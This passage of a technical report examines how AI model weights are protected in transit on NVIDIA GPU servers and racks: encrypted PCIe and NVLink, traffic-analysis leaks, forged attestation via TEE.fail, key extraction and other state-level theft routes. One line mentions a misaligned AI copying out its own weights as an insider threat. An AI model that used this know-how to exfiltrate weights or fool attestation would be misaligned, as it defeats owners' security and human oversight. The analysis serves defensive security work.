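The first row adds the exchange to the measured times of 13.95 and 15.8 seconds. The second assumes that the company spreads the same batch over four times as many servers, which cuts the calculation time to a quarter but leaves the gradients the same size. Both rows assume that communication between servers does not overlap with calculation. Good software would overlap some or all of it in the first case, but in the second there is much less calculation to overlap it with.

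The path could also be faster or slower than 10 GB/s. Using several CUDA contexts per GPU might raise the speed, but the CPU has to handle incoming and outgoing data at once and the network traffic also needs encryption, which could lower it. Fully sharded training across servers would slow down more than this example because it sends weights as well as gradients.

Average speeds on one server are also a poor guide to delays in a large job. In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest one. If CC mode occasionally holds up a launch or a copy for much longer than usual, a job on eight GPUs will rarely be affected, while a job on 10,000 may be delayed on almost every step. None of the published test results show how often this happens. Hardware failures also force large jobs to restart more often, and each restart requires new attestation and reloading the weights. Asad and Grunseid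 didn't measure the time for attestation or for starting a confidential virtual machine.

A Vera Rubin rack would keep traffic among 72 GPUs on encrypted NVLink and avoid the CPU's software encryption, but the results from eight GPUs don't show how the fixed delay grows. A ring all-reduce takes 142 steps across 72 GPUs, compared with 14 across eight. If the delay of about 11 microseconds occurs once per all-reduce, the longer ring hardly matters, but if it occurs at every step, a small all-reduce would take about 1.6 milliseconds longer, which would rule out rings for generating text across a whole rack. A company planning a large confidential training run could answer most of these questions by testing its own model on two racks with its intended batch size per server.

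## Where plaintext still crosses boards and cables

An HGX server encrypts a weight shard in transit only if the operator has turned on a confidential mode. Even then, some links carry plaintext unless the owner of the weights adds encryption. Take a 17.5 GB shard, one-eighth of a model with 70 billion weights. On an HGX H200 in Protected PCIe mode, it travels as follows:

1. A disk or network card delivers the file to pages that the CVM shares with the host. The host can read these pages, so the owner needs to have encrypted the file beforehand. The CVM then decrypts it in private memory.
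2. The driver encrypts the shard again and sends it over PCIe through a bounce buffer. The GPU decrypts it and stores it in its own memory.
3. When another GPU needs the shard, the first one sends it over NVLink in plaintext, across the baseboard and through an NVSwitch chip.
4. If the shard has to go to another server, the GPU encrypts it and returns it to the CVM, which has to encrypt it once more for the network.

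An HGX B300 in multi-GPU CC mode differs only in the third step, where the GPU encrypts the shard before sending it. If the owner also encrypts the file and the network traffic, no circuit board or cable outside the chip packages carries the shard in plaintext.

### Grace Blackwell racks

NVIDIA writes that many of today's largest AI deployments run on its Blackwell NVL72 racks. NVLink traffic in these racks is almost certainly plaintext, even though the GPUs are Blackwells. NVIDIA hasn't stated this outright, so the conclusion rests on indirect evidence.

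The obstacle is the CPU. NVIDIA offers NVLink encryption on Blackwell as part of a mode that needs a CVM, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel processors with TDX and AMD processors with SEV as suitable hosts. Grace is an Arm processor, and it doesn't support Arm's equivalent, CCA, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* The reply's explanation is that NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished the specification and didn't want to delay the chip. This agrees with the "NA" for Grace in NVIDIA's comparison with Vera, and with TechSpot's report that NVIDIA did not offer confidential computing across CPU and GPU with Grace.

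NVIDIA's software documents are consistent with this. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the hardware list for its confidential containers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. A draft version adds the HGX B300, but neither version lists a Grace Blackwell rack among its GPU systems. NVIDIA (2026), the release notes for the DGX GB300 NVL72, lists multicast and in-switch reduction as features, as does NVIDIA's *Features* for the GB200 version. Blackwell's CC mode turns off both features. The GB300 release also includes gdrcopy, a library based on GPUDirect RDMA, which CC mode blocks.

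Some sources suggest that other Grace Blackwell systems do support confidential computing. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips lack the feature, as NVIDIA's small desktop machine does, and was told that only the desktop chip lacks it. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72, but it lists Intel TDX and AMD SEV as the CPU protections, and the rack has neither. The text was probably written for HGX servers and later applied to the rack. NVIDIA's guide to the Grace Blackwell Superchip mentions Blackwell's advances in confidential computing, but this doesn't establish that they work with Grace.

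The forum reply is the strongest evidence of these, but it may refer only to the GPU, and a single unexplained line is weaker evidence than NVIDIA's own comparison of the two CPUs. VentureBeat also calls Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPU, GPU and NVLink, which would be false if Grace Blackwell already had it.

NVIDIA could perhaps release firmware that encrypts NVLink without a confidential virtual machine. That would protect against someone tapping a cable, but not against a malicious host. Unless NVIDIA documents such an option, owners should assume that the copper spine behind the compute trays carries plaintext. In fully sharded training across the rack, the entire model crosses that spine on every pass.

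The shard also appears to cross the other links in these racks in plaintext. It travels from Grace to the GPU over NVLink-C2C, and NVIDIA describes encryption for that link only with the Vera CPU. On its way to another GB300 rack, it crosses a PCIe Gen6 link from the GPU to a ConnectX-8 card, which can encrypt it only after it arrives.

### Vera Rubin and the full inventory

According to NVIDIA's announcement, a Vera Rubin NVL72 would encrypt the shard on NVLink-C2C, NVLink and PCIe. The ConnectX-9 network cards connect to the Vera CPUs, so a shard going to another rack presumably returns over NVLink-C2C before it crosses PCIe to a card. Encryption will matter even more if the NVLink network extends beyond the rack. NVIDIA's roadmap includes domains of up to 1,152 GPUs, with optical connections.

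The table entries apply when the operator has turned on confidential mode, if the system has one. "Optional" means that the owner or operator has to add encryption separately. "Undocumented" means that the source describes the system but doesn't mention encryption on that link.

| Link | HGX H200 | HGX B300 | GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to CPU | Optional: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Optional: Asad and Grunseid | Optional: NVIDIA | Optional: NVIDIA |
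| CPU to its memory | Encrypted: Verma and Drean | Encrypted: Verma and Drean | Undocumented: NVIDIA | Undocumented: NVIDIA |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Encrypted: Verma and Drean | Undocumented, probably plaintext: NVIDIA | Encrypted: NVIDIA |
| GPU to its memory, inside the package | Plaintext: Verma and Drean | Plaintext: Verma and Drean | Plaintext: Verma and Drean | Undocumented, probably plaintext: NVIDIA |
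| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Plaintext: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Encrypted: Verma and Drean | Undocumented, probably plaintext: NVIDIA | Encrypted: NVIDIA |
| CPU or GPU to network card | Optional: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Optional: Asad and Grunseid | Undocumented, probably plaintext: NVIDIA | Encrypted: NVIDIA |
| Network card to other servers | Optional: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Optional: Nertney and Mandakolathur | Optional: NVIDIA | Optional: NVIDIA |

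The HGX B300 column describes a system that people have run and timed. The Vera Rubin column rests on NVIDIA's announcement alone.

### From one server to another

Because CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, data for another server has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across to the other server's CPU and on to the other GPU, as Asad and Grunseid describe. It can't use pinned memory on the way either, which is how network software normally makes such a detour bearable. For a shard that moves between two HGX B300 servers, the secure route is:

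1. The first GPU encrypts the shard and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The first CVM decrypts it into private memory.
3. That CVM encrypts it with a key it shares with the second server's CVM, and leaves the ciphertext in shared memory for the network card.
4. The second CVM receives the ciphertext and decrypts it.
5. It encrypts the shard again for its own GPU.
6. The second GPU decrypts it.

The CPUs perform four of these six cryptographic operations. At about 10 GB/s, the 17.5 GB shard takes 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.175 seconds at a ConnectX-8 card's full speed. Using several CUDA contexts per GPU, which raised copy speeds to 34 GB/s in Yin and Wang's tests, might cut the time to about half a second. Encryption for the network shouldn't be the bottleneck, since a single Xeon core can encrypt up to 13.9 GB/s.

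The customer has to carry out the third step by setting up an encrypted network between the CVMs and making sure that the training program uses it. Asad and Grunseid list the traffic that CC mode encrypts as CPU–GPU copies, commands to the GPU and NVLink, and Verma and Drean give a similar list. Neither list includes the network, and common training libraries send their network messages unencrypted. A customer who starts an ordinary training job across several CVMs could therefore send weights and gradients out in plaintext, even though every GPU has passed attestation.

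The detour also affects companies that only serve models. Some of them process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to send stored attention values between the two. For Llama 3.3 70B, these values take up about 330 KB per token at two bytes each, or 10.7 GB for a prompt of 32,768 tokens. Sending that much data takes a tenth of a second on a ConnectX-8 card. At 10 GB/s it takes about a second, and the user would notice a pause before the answer. Asad and Grunseid call this arrangement a harder integration problem under CC mode but didn't measure it.

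Confidential training has gone beyond benchmarks, though it is unclear how many servers it has spanned. Verma and Drean mention working with a partner, Workshop Labs, to measure the overhead of post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights, on several Hopper GPUs, but they don't give the number of servers. If the project used Protected PCIe mode, its NVLink traffic was in plaintext. Anyone who offers confidential training on several servers should be able to explain how the CVMs verify one another and what encrypts the traffic between them.

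### Encryption in the network card

Network cards can encrypt traffic in hardware, which is much faster than using the CPU. The main standards differ in where they decrypt:

| Standard | What it encrypts | Where it decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ethernet frames on one cable | At the other end of that cable, so at every switch |
| IPsec | IP packets between two endpoints | At the receiving card, server or gateway |
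| PSP | IP traffic, with a key for each connection | At the receiving card or server |

With MACsec, the operator has to trust every network switch, just as link IDE requires trust in a PCIe switch. IPsec and PSP can keep the switches from seeing plaintext. Google designed PSP so that a card can handle huge numbers of connections while storing little about each one. None of the three protects native InfiniBand traffic, because InfiniBand uses its own packet format. Many training clusters run on InfiniBand, and NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards support both it and Ethernet.

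NVIDIA says that ConnectX-9 accelerates IPsec and PSP and promises "near-native network performance", but gives no encryption speed. It does give speeds for its BlueField cards, which handle storage and other infrastructure work:

| | Speed |
|---|---|
| BlueField-3, encryption | 400 Gb/s |
| BlueField-4, encryption | 800 Gb/s |
| ConnectX-8 network bandwidth per GPU | 800 Gb/s |
| ConnectX-9 network bandwidth per GPU | 1,600 Gb/s |

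A BlueField-4 could thus encrypt half of what one Rubin GPU can send. Each Rubin GPU gets its 1,600 Gb/s from two 800 Gb/s connections. BlueField-4 contains a ConnectX-9 chip, and if every ConnectX-9 encrypts as fast as that one, two could just keep up with the GPU. This is an inference from the specifications, so a buyer should ask for a measurement.

When weights come from network storage, the storage card can limit loading speed more than PCIe encryption does. NVIDIA's reference design for the HGX B300 uses one BlueField-3 card for storage, which takes 20 seconds to deliver a terabyte at 400 Gb/s. Eight GPUs can load that terabyte through their bounce buffers in about 12.5 seconds, so the encrypted copies should add little time if they overlap with the download. With a card twice as fast, the download would take 10 seconds and the encrypted copies would be the bottleneck.

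The larger weakness is that a card can encrypt only data that has already reached it. On a GB300 rack, IPsec would protect the optical fibers to other racks but leave traffic on the PCIe link between the GPU and the card in plaintext. On an HGX server in CC mode, a CVM that relied on the card for encryption would first have to put plaintext in shared memory, where the host could read it. The card's fast encryption therefore cannot replace the CPU's slow encryption if the host is the suspected attacker.

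Vera Rubin could close this gap, since IDE would encrypt the PCIe link and TDISP would let the CVM verify the card before trusting it. The customer's protection also depends on who controls the card. NVIDIA presents ASTRA, the security architecture of BlueField-4, as a control point for the companies that build and run AI infrastructure. If such a company's BlueField holds the IPsec keys, the company can read the traffic, so the encryption protects the customer only from outsiders.

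### Plaintext inside the GPU package

On Hopper and Blackwell, a shard that has arrived safely sits in the GPU's memory as plaintext. Verma and Drean state that the GPU's cores and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) work on unencrypted data, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU decrypts and authenticates data before processing it. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, and Supermicro claims that code and data remain encrypted during computation, but both claims are wrong for these GPUs.

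The confusion may come partly from NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur also mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which a reader could easily take to mean the GPU encrypts its HBM. The phrase fits their description of the data path only if the keys encrypt data as it enters or leaves.

Verma and Drean's explanation also needs a small correction. They write that everything outside the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor, has to be encrypted. That rule would include HBM, which consists of separate dies stacked beside the GPU. NVIDIA instead sets the boundary at the package, the sealed unit that contains the GPU and its memory. The CPU does encrypt ordinary server memory, which sits in sockets on a circuit board, where an interposer fits easily. To tap HBM, an attacker would have to open the package and reach very fine wiring without destroying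 it.

Speed is a likely reason for leaving HBM unencrypted. A Rubin GPU moves up to 22 TB/s to and from its memory, six times its combined two-way NVLink bandwidth. Encrypting that traffic would take about 690 of the hypothetical 32 GB/s AES engines used in earlier estimates. NVIDIA's list of encrypted paths doesn't include HBM, although VentureBeat writes that Vera Rubin encrypts "every bus". NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect GPU memory and register states, which access controls could do without encryption.

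Those access controls protect the plaintext from software. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode disables JTAG, a port that engineers use to debug chips, and clears its state before the CVM shuts down. If a bug in the GPU's firmware let an attacker read memory, the attacker would get usable weights without a key.

### What a listener learns from ciphertext

The size, timing and destination of encrypted packets can reveal a good deal about the model and how people use it, though not its weights.

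Suppose a dense model with 48 layers and 8,192 values per token runs on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism and serves one user. Each new token requires 96 all-reduces, two per layer. Each all-reduce handles 16 KB, and each GPU in a ring sends about 29 KB to complete it. An eavesdropper who counts 96 equal bursts per token and measures their size can infer 48 layers and a width of 8,192, assuming two-byte values. The usual rule of thumb, 12 × layers × width², then gives roughly 39 billion weights. In fully sharded training, the eavesdropper can estimate the model's size more directly by adding up the data in one all-gather pass.

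Traffic timing reveals how much a model is being used. A model normally generates one token per step, so counting the steps gives the length of the answer, and the long burst before them gives the approximate length of the prompt. With many users at once, the bursts grow with the number of requests, which shows how busy the service is. The operator can also learn this from the GPU's power draw, without a tap. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Nemotron-3-Super-120B on one B200 in CC mode, the GPU drew 545 watts with 16 simultaneous requests, 672 with 32 and 712 with 64.

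Mixture-of-experts models may leak something about the text they process. Because each token goes to particular experts, the amount of data sent to each GPU depends on the text. If the model is public, a listener could run known prompts on a copy, record the traffic patterns and look for similar ones on the tapped links. This should work best with a single user, since a large batch mixes many people's tokens.

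TDISP is faster than a bounce buffer but could leak more about access patterns through the addresses on PCIe packets. With bounce buffers, all data passes through the same staging area, so the address reveals little about where the data came from. With TDISP, the packet header contains the address of the page the GPU is requesting. If an operator keeps some experts' weights in host memory, a listener could see which ones the GPU fetches, unless the ports hide that part of the address.

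NVIDIA takes some precautions against leaks of this kind inside the machine, but they don't change what a tap on a cable picks up. Full CC mode disables performance counters, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. A separate mode for developers keeps the encryption but allows the counters, so it is unsuitable for sensitive production work. CC mode also restricts fine-grained GPU timers, as Asad and Grunseid found when their timing software returned negative values.

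Padding could hide the sizes with modest overhead. If the 48-layer model always sent as much data as it would for 64 users, each GPU would send 1.8 MB per all-reduce. At NVLink 5's full speed, the 96 all-reduces for each token would take about 0.2 milliseconds, which is small compared with a step that typically lasts several milliseconds. Hiding the timing would add much more overhead, because the GPUs would have to keep exchanging dummy data when nobody is using the model.

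## What encrypted links do against a state-level attacker

A listener who records only ciphertext may learn how large a model is, but should not be able to recover its weights. A state intelligence service would try to break or bypass the encryption. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sets the usual standard for this threat. It defines five security levels, the highest of which, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

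The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, is turning this level into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and use access their government has built up over decades. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft has no legal force, but NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data center security, alongside a RAND standard for the less demanding Level 3.

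### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerator links

Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators that handle protected weights to encrypt all traffic between chips, naming NVLink as an example. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode does not meet this requirement, and Grace Blackwell racks almost certainly don't either.

Link encryption is only one of the requirements. The weights must also arrive encrypted from their source, and only the accelerator may decrypt them. It has to shut the host out of its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before letting the host back in. Blackwell's multi-GPU CC mode meets some of the requirements:

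| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Blackwell, multi-GPU CC mode |
|---|---|
| Encrypt links between accelerators | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| Run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Yes |
| Decrypt weights only inside the accelerator | Not by default, because the CVM handles them in plaintext |
| Let the accelerator control its own memory isolation | No, it depends on the CPU's TEE |
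| Have accelerators authenticate each other without relying on the host | Undocumented |
| Protect against tampering wherever data is in plaintext | No documented protection |
| Prevent approved operations from leaking weights in combination | No |

The last requirement addresses an unusual attack. A malicious host that can run only approved operations on the GPU might still find an order in which they gradually copy the weights into an output, even if each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce a fixed sequence, or merging operations into larger ones that somebody has checked.

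They list the supply of suitable accelerators as an open question because new hardware security features take years to develop. On today's hardware, encrypted links keep weights secret only if the keys stay inside the chips, attestation identifies the right machine, the firmware works as documented, recorded traffic stays unreadable, and the attacker has no easier way to steal the weights.

### Keys inside the chips

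Encryption moves the attacker's target from the wire to the chips at either end. A running GPU contains the session keys, and its memory contains weights in plaintext. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model without defining where basic attacks end. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of opening the GPU package and probing the connections between the cores and the memory. According to the paper, NVIDIA doesn't encrypt that memory because NVIDIA considers this attack highly impractical.

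That assumption is fair for a dishonest technician but weaker for an organization with $1 billion. The attack would still be very hard, because a reset destroys the session keys, so the GPU has to keep running while somebody opens it. But the reward could be large, since every GPU in fully sharded training receives the whole model on each pass.

The GPU's permanent identity may be an easier target. Each GPU derives the key that signs its attestation reports from a unique secret in its fuses, which survives a power cut. A state could buy GPUs on the open market and spend years learning to read the fuses, destroying as many chips as necessary. With one extracted secret, it could build a device that passes for a genuine GPU. If it then got that device into the victim's server, the victim would send the device the weights over an encrypted link.

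There seems to be no public example of anyone extracting this secret from an NVIDIA data center GPU. NVIDIA runs a service that tells customers whether it has revoked a GPU's certificate, but NVIDIA can only revoke a certificate if it knows the secret was stolen. A company that owns its GPUs can defend itself better by recording their certificates and refusing all others, which makes an identity stolen from a chip bought elsewhere useless.

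A state might also tamper with the chip before the customer receives it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Link encryption does not protect against this because the compromised chip has the keys.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks attestation. It uses a small piece of hardware placed between a memory module and its motherboard slot (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1,000, using secondhand parts and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of equipment.

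The attack exploits the deterministic memory encryption in server CPUs, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. The researchers watched the ciphertext while the CPU performed a known calculation and worked out the secret values used in it. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign reports that any computer was running a genuine TDX environment. They also extracted signing keys from software inside an AMD CVM.

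This undermines GPU attestation because NVIDIA's design relies on the CPU to host the CVM. The researchers took a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Together with the forged CPU report, this let them run AI programs without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. Nobody extracted a key from a GPU, so Schneier on Security slightly overstates the result for NVIDIA when it writes that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The difference hardly matters to a customer about to release a model's decryption key.

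If an AI company stores its weights encrypted and sends the key to any server that passes attestation, an attacker with a forged attestation report receives the key and decrypts the stored weights in ordinary memory. Even flawless PCIe and NVLink encryption would not prevent this, because the attacker never needs access to those links.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, preceded TEE.fail, both on older servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap came from the same researchers as TEE.fail. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a module costing less than 50 euros for Battering RAM. TEE.fail matters more for current AI servers because it works with DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested has Xeon 6 processors.

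Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the problem on existing processors. Intel says its protections don't cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption hardware.

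These replies conflict with NVIDIA's stated goal. In August 2025, about ten weeks before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that NVIDIA aims to ensure that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD for the DDR part, and both companies exclude it, so a customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect protection that no supplier provides.

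Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a server is, or accepting only specific CPUs in buildings known to be secure. Restricting the CPUs would work well for a large AI company with its own data centers. A key extracted from any other processor would be useless, so the attacker would need physical access to one of the company's own machines. This is a big improvement, but attestation then depends on the buildings' physical security.

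A different GPU design could remove the dependence on the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that leaves the CPU outside the trust boundary. If the weights were in plaintext only on the accelerator, an interposer on the server's memory would capture only ciphertext that even the CPU couldn't decrypt.

### What researchers found in NVIDIA's firmware and drivers

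Customers can't inspect most of the code that protects their data. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how much of NVIDIA's protection they could verify from outside. With their modified H100 driver, they traced six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU, and they examined the shared memory that a malicious host can read:

| Traffic | What the host can see or change |
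|---|---|
| Driver calls to the GPU's system processor | Can read the headers and alter the order of calls, but not read the contents |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Can estimate the size from how long a transfer takes |
| Reports of memory errors | Can see when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Can read and change some queue data and signals in the setup channel |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Can read the commands and alter the "finished" signals |
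| CUDA programs, including ordinary copies of weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed-source |

The unknown path normally carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's software fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, as one would expect if it encrypts everything, but they couldn't follow the data any further.

They also tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million register addresses that the H100 exposes to the host through its main control region. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned a value, and the researchers have asked NVIDIA what these registers do and why the host needs them.

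None of the experiments recovered a key or any weights. The unprotected "finished" signals look like the most serious finding for secrecy, because a host that forged one might cause the driver to treat GPU memory as erased when it was not. The GPU's firewall should still stop the host from reading the remaining data. The other leaks mostly reveal activity. A state attacker could use them to time a more powerful attack, but would still need a separate flaw to get the model.

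The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper includes no response from the company. They mention that an older driver reused a key from another channel to sign its memory-erasing commands and that newer versions have a dedicated key, but they don't attribute this change to their report.

The experiments used one H100, so they reveal nothing about NVLink encryption on Blackwell, whose design NVIDIA hasn't published.

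### Recording now and decrypting later

An attacker who can't read encrypted traffic today can store it and wait for a better way to break the encryption. The encrypted copy of a model with a trillion weights is about 2 TB at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single disk. On a server with bounce buffers, a malicious host can save the ciphertext straight from shared memory, without a tap.

AES-256 is unlikely to be the weak point, because the best known general attack with a quantum computer would need around 2^128 steps. The key exchange is more vulnerable. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the driver and the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the other's value with its own secret. A listener who records both public values could calculate the shared result with a large quantum computer, though no one has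 publicly shown a way to do it with an ordinary one.

One solved exchange would expose everything that a GPU had sent or received over PCIe in that session. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the software derives from the shared secret on an H100, including all the keys for copying data. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of the model, the attacker has to solve eight exchanges. NVLink traffic might also be at risk if the driver distributes the NVLink keys over the same PCIe sessions, but NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how the driver distributes them. PCIe IDE would have the same weakness, since its keys also travel inside an SPDM session.

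Post-quantum algorithms, which should resist both classical and quantum computers, would protect traffic recorded after the switch to them. DMTF, which maintains the SPDM protocol, added support for them in version 1.4 in 2025. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only Diffie-Hellman, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced post-quantum key exchange for its GPUs. A model's owner can use post-quantum encryption to deliver the weights to the CVM, but can't add it to the connection between the CVM and the GPU without NVIDIA's help.

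Signatures need replacing too, because each H100 has an elliptic-curve key pair as its identity, and a quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. Replacing them is less urgent, since a signature forged in 2035 doesn't expose traffic recorded in 2026. It may be harder, though, because the identity depends on secrets and code that NVIDIA built into the chip.

A long delay before anyone can decrypt a recording would make the theft much less harmful, because a ten-year-old model will probably have little commercial or military value.

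But owners can't count on a long delay. An attacker who discovered a mathematical weakness in the Diffie-Hellman variant that a GPU uses could read old recordings without a quantum computer. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's, so owners of valuable weights should ask NVIDIA now when it will support post-quantum SPDM.

### Easier routes to the weights

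A tap on a GPU link is rarely the simplest way to steal a model. RAND's 2024 report covers 38 distinct attack vectors, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* lists running unauthorized code and using compromised credentials among the report's nine categories. Encrypted links are irrelevant to many of these methods:

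| Route | Do encrypted links stop it? | A measure in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tap on a cable or circuit board | Yes, while the keys are safe | Guarded rooms |
| Implant in a cable or switch | Yes, while the keys are safe | Hardware inspection |
| Compromised hypervisor | Only in combination with a TEE | Memory isolation that the accelerator controls |
| Stolen credentials | No | Approval by two people for operations on weights |
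| Insider with access to the weights | No | Vetting, monitoring and the same two-person approval |
| Malicious code inside the CVM | No | Signed code and a limit on outgoing data |
| Backdoored GPU | No | Supplier checks and X-ray inspection |

A spy can use stolen credentials from another country, against many machines at once, and without knowing anything about NVLink. The login may lead directly to a complete checkpoint in a documented format. Tapping a link, by contrast, requires someone near the right server, special equipment and a way to get the recording out. On an HGX board, it also requires access to 18 connections per GPU.

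Attackers could also steal the weights from backups. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic warns that insecure backups could defeat the protection that a TEE gives the weights during use. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI that tries to copy out its own weights as a kind of insider. Encrypted links can't restrain such a model because it already runs inside the trust boundary.

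A company that still lets a single engineer download its best model should therefore fix that before it pays for encrypted NVLink. But once stolen passwords, insiders and the host no longer offer an easy way in, a state with experience in hardware implants has more reason to attack the links themselves, which SL5 is supposed to withstand.

### Why encryption is still worth having

Encryption can free the owner of the weights from having to trust the host, the cables and the switches. Verifying the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack is much easier than making sure nobody has altered any of its roughly 5,000 copper cables.

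Encryption also makes theft harder to hide. A tap on an unencrypted cable can record traffic for months, and whoever collects the recording needs no further access to read it. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker must also break into a chip, forge attestation or steal a key. These attacks create more chances of detection, and many must be carried out while a particular machine is running.

Technicians in a large data center replace cards, cables and switch trays every day. Encrypted links also let most of them do this work without being able to read the model. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's 2024 report similarly recommended confidential computing in general as standard practice, alongside strict limits on access to weights.

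The overhead of encryption seems reasonable for large training runs on one server. The case for encrypting training across many servers depends on measurements that nobody has published.

### Guarded rooms and tamper-evident racks

Physical protection could substitute for encrypted links in some data centers. The SL5 draft adapts the US rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. It requires a guarded enclosure without gaps, which everyone enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone with a lower clearance needs an escort. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and wireless devices are forbidden.

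These measures directly hinder a tap. Installing monitors on 18 connections would take far longer than the five minutes the underlying rules give guards to respond to an alarm in a room where secrets are out in the open. The attacker would also have to get the recording out, either by sending it through the shielding with a hidden transmitter or by having someone carry a storage device past the guards.

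Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that contain the weights. They don't specify a speed. At 100 KB/s, for example, copying out a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take 231 days. The same connection could carry around 25,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token. That could be enough for a company's internal research, though not for a popular public service. The limit works even if an attacker has all the encryption keys, as long as the network is the only way out.

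RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a similar approach for running finished models. It strictly separates systems and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build such centers today with proven technology. The disadvantages are limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these centers mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

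For Grace Blackwell racks, guards are currently the only realistic option, since these racks apparently can't encrypt NVLink. Guarding the room also preserves in-switch reduction and GPUDirect RDMA. The American rules for secure rooms are a precedent for using physical protection in place of encryption, since they require protected cable routes only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter, requiring guarded, alarmed conduits even for encrypted traffic if it is weight-related and leaves the secure area. They also ask whether encryption can protect long-distance connections from a state at all.

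Guards can't see an implant that was already in a switch tray when it arrived, and one of the two people in the room may be an employee who has been bribed or threatened. Encrypted links would make a switch implant nearly useless, but they do little against someone who can take a GPU apart or attach an interposer to the CPU's memory. Guards can prevent those attacks, so a company needs both protections for SL5. If it can have only one, a well-guarded building with plaintext NVLink is probably safer from a state than a building with encrypted links where strangers can work on the servers unobserved.

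Tamper-evident racks could help connect the two. A simple version has numbered seals that staff check at every shift. A stronger one has sensors that cut the power when someone opens the rack without authorization. On NVIDIA's GPUs, cutting the power would destroy the session keys, and the plaintext in GPU memory would fade soon afterward. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators themselves to detect tampering, and suggest that the chips could respond by erasing sensitive data. Rack sensors would be cruder, but operators could add them to servers they already own.

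Companies that rent GPUs have fewer choices because they can't hire the guards or inspect the building at will. Many data centers will not have the necessary protections. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely require adequate shielding against stray signals. It advises operators to document where the networks between accelerators need more protection. A tenant with valuable model weights could ask for that document, and for a list of the exact CPUs and GPUs in its racks, before relying on an attestation report.
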